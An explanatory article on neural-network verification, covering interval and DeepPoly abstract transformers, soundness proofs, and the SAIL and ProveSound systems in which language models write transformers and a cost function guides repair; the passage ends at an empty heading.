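# Can language models replace experts in writing formal verification code for machine-learning systems?

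## What neural-network verifiers compute and what experts write for them

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as it should on every input in some region. It uses a set of small mathematical rules, one for each kind of operation that networks contain, which specialists have traditionally derived by hand. Verifying the GPU code that runs the networks also relies on specialists, who add logical annotations to the code so that a program can do the rest of the proof. Since 2025, researchers have had large language models write both the rules and the annotations. Judging how well the models do this requires knowing what the rules and annotations are and what makes them correct.

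### Robustness of an image classifier

Verifiers most often try to prove a property called robustness. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits might correctly label an image c as 7. The network is robust on c if it also labels as 7 every image x in which each pixel is lighter or darker than in c by at most some small amount ε, that is, every x with ‖x − c‖∞ ≤ ε. Networks do fail this condition, sometimes on changes that a person would not notice.

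There are too many altered images to run the network on all of them. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, used the example of MNIST, the standard collection of digit images. Each image has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel make 2^784 images. An attacker can search this set for a counterexample, an altered image that the network labels wrongly. Finding one proves that the network fails on some altered images, but a failed search doesn't prove that there are none. A verifier tries to rule out counterexamples by analyzing the whole region of altered images as a single object.

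Verifiers have become good at proving robustness, within limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, which the bound-propagation tool α,β-CROWN won. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained specifically for robustness. The smaller of its two networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, labels 83.54% of the test images correctly. With ε set to 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66.04% of the test images and reached its 1,000-second limit on another 6.58%. It therefore proved robustness for about 79% of the correctly labelled images. That ratio depends on the network, ε and the time allowed, but also on how tight the verifier's rules are, so researchers use it to compare sets of rules.

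### Pushing bounds through a network

Most verifiers for networks of realistic size use abstract interpretation, a method from program analysis. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most popular framework for verifying networks. The verifier computes with sets of numbers where the network computes with single numbers, and it allows only sets of a simple shape so that a computer can store and manipulate them.

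The simplest shape is the interval. A small example from the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has two inputs, x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [2, 3]. The first neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂. Its smallest possible value is 2·0 + 2 = 2 and its largest is 2·1 + 3 = 5, so the verifier records [2, 5]. The next neuron applies ReLU, a common activation function, max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the others unchanged. All of [2, 5] is positive, so the interval stays the same. For a large network, the verifier repeats these steps layer by layer until each output neuron has an interval.

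The verifier then compares the output bounds. A classifier picks the label whose output neuron has the highest value, so if the lower bound for "7" lies above the upper bounds of all other labels, every image in the region gets the label 7 and the proof is complete. If the intervals overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the region may contain a counterexample or the bounds may be too loose.

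Interval arithmetic easily produces loose bounds. Suppose a network computes x + (−x), which is always 0, for x in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for the first term and [−1, 0] for the second, so it gives [−1, 1] for the sum, because it doesn't track that both terms depend on the same x. This looseness accumulates over many layers. Tools like α,β-CROWN partly compensate by splitting a hard region into smaller cases and bounding each one separately, which takes much of the running time.

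### Soundness and precision

An abstract domain is the kind of shape that a verifier uses, such as intervals. An abstract element z is one shape of that kind, such as [2, 5], and its concretization γ(z) is the set of values it stands for, in this case all real numbers from 2 to 5. An operator is one operation in the network, such as an affine layer (a weighted sum plus a constant) or an activation function. For each operator f, the verifier needs an abstract transformer, written F#, which takes an abstract element that bounds the operator's input and returns one that bounds its output. From here on, "transformer" means an abstract transformer, not the neural architecture of the same name.

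Write F for the operator applied to a whole set of values at once. The transformer is sound if

F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z)) for all z.

The left side contains everything the operator can produce from inputs in z, and the right side contains everything the transformer's output allows. Soundness means that the right side includes everything on the left. If every transformer in a verifier is sound, so is their composition, and the bounds at the network's last layer can be trusted without further proof. An unsound transformer can lead the verifier to certify an image as robust when an attack on it exists.

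The words "for all z" make the condition hard to meet, because a transformer can be sound for one input region and unsound for another. Local soundness, meaning soundness on a single region, would be enough for a single proof about a single image. But an expert writing a transformer cannot know which bounds it will receive, since these depend on the network's weights, the image and ε. A reusable transformer therefore has to be globally sound, meaning sound for every abstract element. There are infinitely many of these, and each usually stands for infinitely many values, so testing can refute global soundness but cannot establish it.

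ReLU on intervals shows the difference with almost no mathematics. *SAIL* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2026), which describes a system in which language models write transformers, uses this example to introduce the problem. A candidate that returns [0, 1] for every input interval [l, u] is correct when u ≤ 1, because ReLU then produces only values between 0 and 1. It fails on the input [1, 3], which contains x = 2, because ReLU(2) = 2 is outside [0, 1]. One such counterexample is enough to reject the candidate.

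A transformer that returns [0, max(0, u)] is sound for every interval, because ReLU never returns a negative number and no x up to u can give more than max(0, u). It is also sound to return [0, 0] if u ≤ 0, [l, u] if l ≥ 0, and [0, u] otherwise. A transformer that always returns the set of all real numbers is sound too.

| Transformer | on [−2, −1] | on [−1, 2] | on [1, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range of ReLU | [0, 0] | [0, 2] | [1, 3] |
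| Always [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1], unsound | [0, 1], unsound |
| [0, max(0, u)] | [0, 0] | [0, 2] | [0, 3] |
| Separate cases | [0, 0] | [0, 2] | [1, 3] |
| All real numbers | (−∞, ∞) | (−∞, ∞) | (−∞, ∞) |

The last row satisfies the soundness condition but is useless, because once a verifier has replaced a neuron's bounds with "any real number", it can prove almost nothing about what comes after. The second requirement is therefore precision, which means that the bounds should be as tight as possible. Precision is a matter of degree, and it conflicts with soundness because the easy way to repair an unsound transformer is to loosen its bounds. A report that a language model wrote a sound transformer is incomplete without a measurement of how many images a verifier can certify with it.

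### The DeepPoly domain

For intervals, no ReLU transformer can improve on the version with separate cases. Skill can make more of a difference in richer domains. The richer domain that appears most often in work on language models is DeepPoly, introduced by Singh and colleagues in 2019, which keeps some of the relations between neurons that intervals discard.

DeepPoly stores four bounds for each neuron. Two are numbers, l and u, as before. The other two, L and U, are linear expressions in the values of earlier neurons, such as an upper bound of 0.5·x₃ + 1. The concretization is the set of all points that satisfy every neuron's constraints. For an affine layer, the linear bounds are exact because L and U can both be the layer's own formula. The bounds for ReLU are also exact when the input interval lies entirely on one side of zero, because the output is then either always 0 or always equal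 to the input.

When the interval crosses zero (l < 0 < u), the graph of ReLU is flat from (l, 0) to the origin, then climbs at 45 degrees to (u, u). The lowest straight line that stays above the graph joins its two ends and is given by y = u(x − l)/(u − l). There are two natural choices for a line below the graph. The line y = 0 matches the flat part but falls further below the climbing part as x increases, while y = x matches the climbing part but falls below the flat part for negative x. Using both lower lines with the upper line would enclose the graph in the smallest possible triangle.

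DeepPoly nevertheless allows only one lower line per neuron. With two, each later neuron that adds up p of these values would have 2^p possible lower bounds, and the analysis would become infeasible within a few layers. So the transformer computes the area between the upper line and each lower candidate, which is ½·u·(u − l) for the horizontal line and ½·(−l)·(u − l) for the diagonal, and keeps the line with the smaller area. This means it chooses the horizontal line when the interval extends at least as far to the left of zero as to the right.

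A toy network from Singh and colleagues shows how linear bounds help a verifier complete a proof. Two pixels p and q each range over [−1, 1]. The first layer computes p + q and p − q, both of which lie in [−2, 2], and applies ReLU to each, giving a and b. The ReLU transformer records the linear bounds a ≤ 0.5(p + q) + 1 and b ≤ 0.5(p − q) + 1, along with a constant upper bound of 2 for each. The next neuron computes a + b. The constant bounds give an upper bound of 4 for this sum. If the verifier substitutes the linear bounds instead, q cancels, the sum is at most p + 2, and the upper bound drops to 3. The true maximum is 2, so some slack remains. At the end of the network, one output lies in [1, 5.5] and the other in [0, 2]. These intervals overlap, so comparing them can't prove that the first output is always larger. But both outputs include the value of one shared neuron as a term. When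 the verifier subtracts the second output from the first, that term cancels and the difference is at least 1, so the proof succeeds.

### The expert's work

The expert's first task is to design these lines. Beyond intervals, a domain generally has no best transformer, only many that are each tighter in some places and looser in others. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* says that at this point "designing abstract transformers becomes an art", with little to indicate in advance which choice will do well in practice. Every operator needs its own design. For the S-shaped sigmoid function, if the whole interval is positive, DeepPoly's lower line is the chord between the two ends of the curve. Otherwise, it is a line from the left end whose slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends.

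Then the expert has to prove the design sound. For the ReLU lines, this takes a few lines of algebra. The claim is that max(0, x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) whenever l ≤ x ≤ u and l < 0 < u. If x is negative, the left side is 0 and the right side cannot be negative, since x ≥ l. If x is zero or positive, multiplying out reduces the claim to x·(−l) ≤ u·(−l), which holds because −l is positive and x ≤ u. The sigmoid needs a different argument, based on the function's curvature, and nearly every other operator needs its own. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) describes such pen-and-paper proofs as the normal practice for new verifiers and as the reason a small group of experts does most of the development. The paper introduces ProveSound, a program that automates these proofs. ProveSound requires the transformers to be written in ConstraintFlow,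 a compact specification language in which all of DeepPoly fits into 20 lines.

The last part is to implement the transformer so that it runs fast on real networks, and a correct proof does not guarantee correct code. Computers round their results, so a bound that holds for real numbers can fail slightly in floating-point arithmetic. In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues pointed out that two well-known earlier verifiers were unsound for this reason. An implementer also has to follow conventions within a domain. For example, when DeepPoly uses the diagonal as its lower line, the plain lower bound must be l, even though ReLU never goes below 0, because other parts of the analysis assume that the plain bounds contain every value the linear bounds allow.

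Verifying GPU kernels requires a different kind of hand-written component, annotations in the code. A kernel is a small program that carries out one computation, such as a matrix product, in many parallel threads on a graphics processor. If two threads write to the same memory location at the same time, the result can be wrong, and tests are poor at catching this. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) describes a sigmoid kernel, written by the language model GPT-4.1, that compiled and passed repeated unit tests even though several groups of threads collide on the last few elements of an array when its length is not a multiple of four. A program verifier such as VerCors can rule out these collisions for all inputs, but someone must first annotate the code with preconditions, postconditions, loop invariants, and permissions that specify which thread may read or write which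 location. A permission of 1 lets a thread write, and a smaller fraction only lets it read. VerCors ensures that the permissions for one location never add up to more than 1, so two threads can never both have write access to it. A typical precondition grants each thread write access to the one array element whose index matches the thread's own number. More complicated indexing requires extra hints, and even with them the verifier fails to verify some correct kernels. A successful check covers only what the annotations express. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) notes that such a check does not by itself establish that a kernel computes the same numbers as the PyTorch program (the high-level description of the network) that it implements.

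### What "replace" could mean

One could say a language model replaces the expert if it can produce a correct component even once in many attempts. Such rare success is useful when a checker can reject the wrong candidates, because the failed attempts use only computing time and don't make a sound transformer for a new operator any less sound.

A user with a new operator wants the model to succeed reliably, so that they can reasonably expect a usable result when they run it. Only a success rate over repeated attempts can support a claim of reliability, because the best of several attempts is weak evidence of it.

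In the strictest sense, replacing experts means that no expert prepares or checks the work. Someone designed the specification language, picked the worked examples that the model sees, wrote the checker, and decided which property was worth proving. If those tasks require a specialist in abstract interpretation, the specialist's job has changed but still exists.

These readings lead to different judgements of one entry in the 2026 competition. A two-person team at Stony Brook University entered Vibecheck, a complete verifier that they had created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It finished second of thirteen tools, with 2278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2344.0, which is a striking success by the first reading. But one team member was Stanley Bak, who co-wrote Ladner and colleagues' report and whose group also entered an older verifier, nnenum, which came eleventh.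 One entry is too little evidence to tell how often the same effort would succeed, or how it would go for somebody who could not tell a sound bound from an unsound one. The organisers also score answers instance by instance, with 10 points for a correct result and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one. This gives entrants a strong incentive to make their tools sound, but it tests the tools only on particular regions, and entrants do not have to prove that a transformer is sound for all regions.

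## How a language model is made to write a transformer

SAIL has a language model design the bounds and a separate program prove them sound, which covers the first two parts of the expert's work. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) described the system in a November preprint, *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*. Gu and colleagues published a revised version under the name SAIL in June 2026 at PLDI, a programming languages conference. The user supplies an operator and an abstract domain. SAIL then requests candidate transformers from a model, checks them, and sends the most promising failed candidate back to the model, until a candidate passes or the attempts run out. If the checker is correct, it rejects every unsound candidate the model produces.

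### The ConstraintFlow language

The model writes in ConstraintFlow, the specification language that ProveSound requires. Most existing verifiers are large programs that mix mathematics with pointer arithmetic and other implementation details, so a checker would first have to extract the mathematics. A ConstraintFlow program contains only the mathematics, and a separate compiler turns it into code that runs on actual networks.

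A program first declares what the verifier stores for each neuron, then defines the transformers. For DeepPoly, the program declares the four bounds l, u, L and U, and the condition that the neuron's value lies between each pair. In a transformer, `prev` is the operator's input neuron and `curr` is its output neuron. Square brackets select a stored bound, so `prev[l]` is the input's lower bound. Without brackets, `prev` means the input's unknown value, so `prev/6 + 0.5` is a linear bound rather than a number.

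A DeepPoly transformer has to end with four expressions, for l, u, L and U in that order. For ReLU on an interval above zero, they are `(prev[l], prev[u], prev, prev)`. Conditional expressions have the form `condition ? A : B`, which means A if the condition holds and B otherwise. B can contain further conditions.

The language also has commands that process a linear expression term by term. The `map` command applies a function to each term once, while `traverse` repeats this layer by layer, which is how DeepPoly substitutes earlier bounds into later ones. Affine layers need these commands, but a typical activation function does not.

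### One round of the loop

In each round, the model answers a prompt with a batch of candidates. SAIL extracts the code from each candidate and passes it to a validator. Like the front end of a compiler, the validator parses the code and checks for six classes of error that Gu and colleagues often saw in model output.

| Class of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Unmatched delimiters | an opening parenthesis with no closing one |
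| Illegal keywords or logical operators | `&&` where ConstraintFlow has `and` |
| Misuse of reserved words | the keyword `transformer` at the start of a function definition |
| Undefined names or invalid function calls | a variable that the program never declares |
| Malformed access to a neuron's bounds | `prev.l` for `prev[l]` |
| Type errors | adding a true-or-false value to a neuron |

When the validator finds an error, SAIL calls the model again to repair the code. The repair prompt contains the error message, the faulty code and an instruction to return only the corrected code. If the error fits none of the six classes, the message is a generic "Unknown Error". The validator then checks the new version, and SAIL discards the candidate if it still fails after a fixed number of tries. Many earlier synthesis systems discarded faulty candidates and generated new ones. Gu and colleagues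 prefer repair because a candidate with a syntax error may contain a good design.

SAIL sends valid candidates to the soundness checker, ProveSound. It returns the first one that passes and ends the whole run. If none passes, SAIL scores the unsound candidates with a cost function, which increases with how far true outputs fall outside the claimed bounds. It keeps the candidate with the lowest cost, but replaces the current best only if the new candidate's cost is lower by more than 0.0001. The next prompt includes the best unsound candidate, its cost and its counterexample, so the model can revise that candidate instead of starting over.

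This stopping rule ignores precision. The cost function assigns zero to every sound transformer, including the useless one that always returns the set of all real numbers. SAIL never compares two sound candidates, so if a loose one passes first, the user gets it. The results are usually tight anyway. Gu and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that the prompt shows the model a precise example, so early candidates tend to have bounds that are too tight, and the search then loosens them only where a counterexample requires it. This is plausible, but nothing in the loop enforces tight bounds.

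When the attempts run out, the algorithm in the paper's preprint returns the best unsound candidate, with a flag marking the failure. A user who missed the flag would have installed a transformer that can wrongly certify networks. The published version keeps the flag but returns a default transformer that is supposed to be sound. For most operators, the default output is the set of all real numbers. For five functions that the paper treats as monotonic, including ReLU and HardSigmoid, the default uses the function's values at the two ends of the input interval. One of the five, HardSwish, is not monotonic, so its default is unsound. Gu and colleagues report that SAIL found a transformer for every operator they tried and never used a default.

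### What ProveSound proves

A global soundness proof has to cover every possible set of input bounds and every network in which a verifier might use the transformer, and networks differ in depth, width and connections. Singh and colleagues, who built ProveSound, handled this variety with what they call a symbolic DNN (deep neural network). It contains only the neurons the transformer refers to, with an unknown in place of every value and bound. For most activation functions, two neurons are enough, the input and the output.

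Call the input x and the output y. The input has the stored bounds l, u, L and U, and the candidate transformer computes new bounds l′, u′, L′ and U′ for the output. ProveSound writes the soundness condition for an operator f as a single formula:

(l ≤ x ≤ u) ∧ (L ≤ x ≤ U) ∧ (y = f(x)) ⇒ (l′ ≤ y ≤ u′) ∧ (L′ ≤ y ≤ U′)

It passes this formula to Z3, an SMT solver, which decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic can be satisfied. Z3 searches for numbers that make the left side true and the right side false. Any such numbers are a counterexample. If Z3 proves that none exist, the transformer is sound for all values of the unknowns.

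Verification is fast for simple operators. ProveSound took 2.2 seconds to verify a DeepPoly transformer for HardSigmoid, an activation function made of three straight pieces. Singh and colleagues also tested the checker by inserting random bugs into correct transformers, and it found the one in HardSigmoid in 0.15 seconds.

ProveSound restricts the network architecture for operators with many inputs. An affine layer adds up a whole layer of neurons, and Z3 requires a formula of fixed length, so ProveSound assumes a maximum number of neurons in the preceding layer and a maximum number of terms in a linear bound. Singh and colleagues set both limits to 2,048 for the affine layers in their main results, and to 10 for pooling operators, which combine a few neighbouring neurons. They also measured how the running time grows for limits up to 8,192. Their theorem guarantees soundness for all networks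 within these limits, with any number of layers and any pattern of connections. The width limit hardly matters for an activation function, which has one input however wide the layer is.

Affine layers also need some human help because they use `traverse`, a loop whose number of iterations ProveSound cannot determine in advance. The programmer has to supply an invariant, a condition that holds before the loop and that each pass preserves. ProveSound checks the invariant before relying on it. If the invariant is correct but too weak, the proof can fail even though the transformer is sound.

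A pass also rests on several assumptions:

- Z3 reasons about exact real numbers, so the proof does not cover floating-point rounding.
- The proof is about the ConstraintFlow program, and the compiler could still introduce a mistake.
- Somebody has to tell ProveSound correctly what the operator computes.
- The declaration at the top of the program has to express the intended condition on the bounds. The solved examples in SAIL's prompt include this declaration in the answer, so it is worth checking that a model has copied it unchanged.

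ProveSound cannot verify some common operators. The formulas for piecewise-linear functions such as HardSigmoid involve only addition, multiplication, division and comparison, so a solver can in principle always decide them, though in the worst case very slowly. Sigmoid and tanh contain exponentials, for which the question may be undecidable, so Singh and colleagues left them out. GELU and ELU, two smooth activation functions that Gu and colleagues gave to SAIL, pose the same problem. The researchers kept the loop running by verifying soundness and writing counterexamples by hand, so "sound" for these two functions means that a person found a proof convincing.

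### Three candidates for HardSigmoid

Gu and colleagues show three candidate transformers for HardSigmoid in the DeepPoly domain. The function is 0 up to x = −3, (x + 3)/6 between −3 and 3, and 1 from x = 3 onward. If an input interval lies entirely within one of these pieces, exact bounds are easy to find. If it contains the bend at −3, the bend at 3, or both, the designer has to choose lines to bound the function.

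The validator rejects the invalid candidate before it reaches ProveSound, because the candidate writes the slope and offset of the climbing part as `attr[alpha]` and `attr[beta]`, which the program does not define. With 1/6 and 1/2 in place of these names, the bounds are sound in every case. For an interval that contains only the lower bend, for instance, the upper line becomes (x − l)/6, which is parallel to the climbing part and above it because l is less than −3. Discarding the candidate would therefore waste a correct design, which supports including a repair step. However, the repair prompt does not state HardSigmoid's formula, so the repair model would have to supply the two numbers itself.

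The unsound candidate is valid ConstraintFlow, and ProveSound refutes it with the input interval [−4, 2] and the value x = 3/2. The true output is (3/2 + 3)/6 = 3/4. The interval contains only the lower bend, so a good upper line is the chord that joins the ends of the graph, from (−4, 0) to (2, 5/6). Its formula is

U′ = (5/36)·x − (5/36)·l, with l = −4.

At x = 3/2 this gives about 0.764, just above the true output. The candidate has nearly the same formula, but with an extra factor of l in the first term:

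U′ = l·(5/36)·x − (5/36)·l = −5/6 + 5/9 = −5/18.

The upper bound at this point is therefore −5/18, but the actual output is 3/4. The other three bounds are correct here. Deleting the stray factor would make the candidate sound, so candidates like this are worth sending back to the model with their counterexamples.

The sound candidate also splits the problem into six cases. It is exact when the interval lies within one piece. When the interval contains one bend, it uses a chord on one side and a constant on the other. When the interval contains both bends, it uses no slanted lines and returns `(0, 1, 0, 1)`, which means only that the output is between 0 and 1. The bounds are correct, and ProveSound accepts the candidate.

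The accepted candidate is much looser than the rejected one on wide intervals. On [−4, 4], its linear bounds are the constants 0 and 1, while the rejected candidate uses the lines (x + 3)/7 and (x + 4)/7, which are only 1/7 apart. These lines are sound, since the stray factor is in a different case. They also keep the output tied to the input, so terms can cancel in later layers. But if both candidates were in one batch, SAIL would return the looser one and stop, although deleting the stray factor would make the other one sound. Gu and colleagues report that SAIL also found a HardSigmoid transformer with slanted lines for wide intervals, so it can do better than constant bounds.

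### What the prompt supplies

A model receives a good deal of expert work before it writes its first candidate. The prompt template first tells the model that it is an expert in formal methods. It then gives the grammar of ConstraintFlow, which matters because a language this new and specialised is unlikely to appear often in training data. After that, it explains DeepPoly's four bounds and provides 21 helper functions and two solved examples. The final request names the new operator, HardSigmoid, without defining it, so the model must already know what the operator computes.

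The two solved examples are the affine layer and the absolute value, whose V-shaped graph resembles that of ReLU. The bounds for the absolute value are exact when the interval lies on one side of zero. When the interval crosses zero, the upper bound is the chord between the ends of the graph and the lower bound is the input. The accepted candidate shows that the same method works for HardSigmoid, with exact bounds on the straight pieces and a chord across each bend. The model must still determine whether each chord lies above or below the graph, because the function bends upwards at −3 and downwards at 3.

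The template suggests using the helper functions in place of the model's own arithmetic. Some are general tools, including two that carry out the whole substitution of bounds back through the layers and include the invariants that ProveSound needs, so the model does not have to invent one for an affine layer. Others nearly supply an answer. `compute_l` and `compute_u` return the smallest and largest of the four products of two neurons' end points, which are exactly the numerical bounds for multiplying those neurons. Another group of functions finds neurons whose lower bound is at least as high as every other neuron's upper bound, and averages them. Singh and colleagues describe this as the main step of a max-pooling transformer.

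HardSwish gets the most help. This activation function is 0 below −3, x(x + 3)/6 between −3 and 3, and x above 3. Five of the helpers are specific to it:

| Helper | What it computes |
|---|---|
| `f2(x)` | x(x + 3)/6, the curved middle part |
| `f1(x)` | the same below 3, and x from 3 upwards |
| `slope(x1, x2)` | the slope of the chord between two points on the curve |
| `intercept(x1, x2)` | the constant term of that chord |
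| `f3(n)` | the larger of the curve's values at the two ends of neuron n's interval |

All five appear, with the same names and formulas, in the hand-written HardSwish transformer that Singh and colleagues published in April 2025. The model must still choose the cases, match a line to each, and notice that the function dips to −3/8 at x = −3/2. This takes real work, and a mistake in any step would make the transformer unsound. But a model that succeeds has combined parts an expert designed, which is weaker evidence of design ability than writing a transformer from scratch.

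HardSigmoid has no helpers, which makes it a better test. Gu and colleagues chose it partly because, by their account, the literature contained no globally sound DeepPoly transformer for it that a model could have memorised. That conflicts with the ProveSound paper, which shares two authors with SAIL and appeared seven months before the SAIL preprint. ProveSound verified a DeepPoly transformer for HardSigmoid in 2.2 seconds. Success on HardSigmoid therefore cannot by itself establish that a model designed something new, although the earlier publication does not show that any model had seen the transformer.

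## The cost function and its convergence theorem

After a failed round, SAIL has several unsound candidates and must choose one to show the model again. ProveSound rejects all of them, so its verdict can't guide the choice. Gu and colleagues instead score each candidate with a cost function. They also prove that a search must end after a limited number of steps if each step lowers the cost by at least a minimum amount. The proof takes a few lines, and most of the difficulty is in its assumptions.

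### Why a verdict gives little direction

Two unsound ReLU transformers for intervals can fail on the same inputs by different amounts. Suppose one returns [0, 0.9·max(0, u)], so its upper bound is 10% too low, and the other always returns [0, 0]. Both fail on exactly the intervals with u > 0, so neither the soundness verdict nor a count of failing intervals would distinguish them. But on [0, 2], the first misses the true output by at most 0.2, and the second by as much as 2.

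A counterexample adds some information by identifying a specific input on which the candidate fails. Older methods such as counterexample-guided synthesis use this effectively by requiring each new candidate to be correct on every counterexample found so far, so each failure removes part of the search space. An earlier system called Amurth uses this method to look for the most precise sound transformer that a given language can express, although Gu and colleagues point out that it may never converge. A language model is not bound by earlier counterexamples, so it can have one in its prompt and still repeat the mistake, or fix the error on that input and introduce one on another. In a June 2026 talk on SAIL, Gu and colleagues described the alternative to their cost function as searching "blindly".

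### From one violated bound to one number

The talk uses the ReLU candidate that always returns [0, 1]. On the input interval [0, 2], consider the point x = 1.5. The candidate claims that the output y satisfies y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 1. The true output is 1.5, which satisfies the first bound and exceeds the second by 0.5, so the violation at this point is 0.5. In general, for a true output m and a bound c, the violation ε is

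max(m − c, 0) if c is an upper bound,

max(c − m, 0) if c is a lower bound.

For a linear bound, c is the height of the line at the same x. For example, the HardSigmoid candidate with the stray factor l puts its upper line at −5/18 where the true output is 3/4, so the violation is 3/4 + 5/18, or about 1.03. The other three DeepPoly bounds contribute nothing.

The next step is to combine these violations into one number. Let A* be the set of all abstract elements on which the candidate fails, and C₁ to C₄ the four bounds it returns. Gu and colleagues write the cost as ℒ, which has nothing to do with the linear bound L. With the maximum as the way of combining, the ideal cost is

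ℒ(F#) = max over z in A*, max over x in γ(z), max over j of ε(f(x), Cⱼ)

SAIL uses the maximum violation as its cost, which is the worst error the candidate makes anywhere. The cost is zero exactly when the transformer is sound, because A* is then empty. The definition allows other ways of combining violations, as long as adding more of them never lowers the result. Gu and colleagues list the mean as another option, but it doesn't meet this condition, because adding a small violation can lower it.

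No program can evaluate the ideal cost by going through all the cases, because A* and γ(z) can both be infinite. SAIL takes the counterexamples that the solver returns, picks a finite sample of points from each, and multiplies each violation by a weight:

sampled cost = max over counterexamples z, max over sampled x of w(x)·ε(x)

w(x) = φ(x) / (sum of φ over all points sampled from z)

φ(x) = log(1 + e^|f′(x)|)

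Here ε(x) is the violation at x. The DeepPoly version of the formula first takes the largest of the four violations, then expands this as their sum. The maximum and the sum are equal when at most one bound fails at a point, as in the examples here.

The weight depends on the operator's slope, f′(x), on the premise that errors matter more and are more likely where the operator changes quickly. The logarithm keeps the weight above zero where the operator is flat. If the weight were equal to the slope, errors there would not count.

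### The cost of a wrong HardSigmoid transformer

Gu and colleagues work through a candidate that Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote for HardSigmoid. When the input interval contains both bends (l < −3 and u > 3), the candidate uses the line joining the two ends of the graph, (x − l)/(u − l), as both its upper and its lower bound. Both bounds can hold only if the graph is straight.

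On the input [−4, 4], the line is x/8 + 1/2. It lies above the graph for negative x, where it fails as a lower bound, and below the graph for positive x, where it fails as an upper bound. The numerical bounds 0 and 1 are correct. Sampling every whole number gives nine points. The table lists the first five, and the other four mirror them.

| x | True output | x/8 + 1/2 | Violation | Weight | Product |
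|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1012 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.1139 | 0.01424 |
| −2 | 0.1667 | 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.1139 | 0.0095 |
| −1 | 0.3333 | 0.375 | 0.0417 | 0.1139 | 0.0047 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1139 | 0 |

The weights come from two values of φ. On the flat parts, the slope is 0 and φ is log 2, or about 0.693. On the climbing part, the slope is 1/6 and φ is about 0.780. Two points lie on the flat parts and seven on the climbing part, so the values of φ add up to about 6.846, and the weight at x = ±3 is 0.780/6.846 ≈ 0.1139. The cost for this counterexample is the largest product, 0.125 × 0.1139 ≈ 0.01424.

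The same calculation for two more counterexamples gives the following:

| Input | Wrong line | Largest violation | Weight there | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−4, 4] | (x + 4)/8 | 0.125 | 0.1139 | 0.01424 |
| [−5, 4] | (x + 5)/9 | 0.222 | 0.1035 | 0.0230 |
| [−5, 5] | (x + 5)/10 | 0.2 | 0.0947 | 0.01895 |

The cost of the candidate is the largest of the three, 0.0230.

### Where the sampled cost misleads

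The weights for each counterexample add up to one, so each extra sample point reduces the weight of the others. If SAIL samples [−4, 4] every half unit instead of every unit, there are 17 points and the values of φ add up to about 12.91. The worst error is still 0.125 at x = ±3, but its weight is only 0.0604, so the cost of the same candidate drops from 0.01424 to about 0.0076, which makes it look almost twice as good.

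When two candidates fail on the same interval and SAIL samples it at the same points, both get the same weights, so the weights don't affect their ranking. But each candidate has its own counterexamples. If the points stay one unit apart, the wrong HardSigmoid line on [−100, 100] has a largest violation of 0.485 and a cost of only 0.0027. The violation is nearly four times as large as on [−4, 4], yet the cost is less than a fifth as large. Even with the spacing unchanged, a solver that returned only [−4, 4] for this candidate would give it a cost of 0.01424 instead of 0.0230. For GELU and ELU, a person supplies the counterexamples, so the score depends on which ones that person chooses.

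Sampling too few points can cause a different error, giving an unsound transformer a cost of zero. The wrong line meets the graph at −4, 0 and 4, so this would happen if the sample contained only those three points. Always including the concrete point where the solver found a failure would prevent this, since the violation there is positive.

The gradient weights do little to correct this. For HardSigmoid, the largest weight in a sample is only about 12% above the smallest. The weights also don't single out the bends, where Gu and colleagues expect most mistakes. Gu and colleagues estimate the slope at x from the operator's values slightly to the left and right. At a bend of HardSigmoid, this gives 1/12, the average of 0 and 1/6, so a bend gets less weight than a point on the sloped part. (The published weight of 0.1139 uses the full slope of 1/6 at x = ±3. With 1/12, the weight would be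 about 0.109 and the cost 0.0136.) A measure of how sharply the slope changes would come closer to the stated aim.

Numerical distance may also be the wrong thing to measure. On [−4, 2], the candidate with the stray factor is wrong by up to 1.39, eleven times the worst error of the single line on [−4, 4]. Yet deleting one symbol makes it sound, while the other candidate needs two new lines. A cost based on the size of the error can therefore rank the candidate that is easier to repair below the other. How much this matters depends on how models revise code, which the formula leaves out.

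### The convergence theorem

Gu and colleagues require a new candidate to beat the current best by a threshold, λ, of 0.0001. Without a threshold, a search could keep finding smaller and smaller improvements forever and never reach a cost of zero. Their Theorem 4.1 gives the number of improvements possible with the threshold.

Let ℒ₀ be the cost of the first candidate and ℒₜ the cost after t successful steps. The theorem has two requirements, that all costs are finite and non-negative, and that every step satisfies

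ℒₜ₊₁ < ℒₜ − λ

It then states that the search reaches zero cost, and so finds a sound transformer, after at most ℒ₀/λ (rounded up) successful steps.

The proof adds up the improvements from each step. The cost is below ℒ₀ − λ after one step, below ℒ₀ − 2λ after two, and below ℒ₀ − tλ after t. Once t reaches ℒ₀/λ, this bound is zero or less. Since a cost cannot be negative, Gu and colleagues conclude that the cost must then be zero. A candidate with zero cost is sound by definition.

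For the HardSigmoid candidate, ℒ₀ is 0.0230 and λ is 0.0001, so the bound is 230 steps. Raising the threshold λ to 0.001 would reduce the bound to 23 steps, but each step would have to lower the cost by ten times as much. Gu and colleagues also suggest that a system could reduce λ when progress stalls, but SAIL keeps it fixed, as the theorem requires. If a system halved λ after every step, the guaranteed improvements would add up to less than twice the first one, and the cost could settle well above zero.

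### What the theorem leaves open

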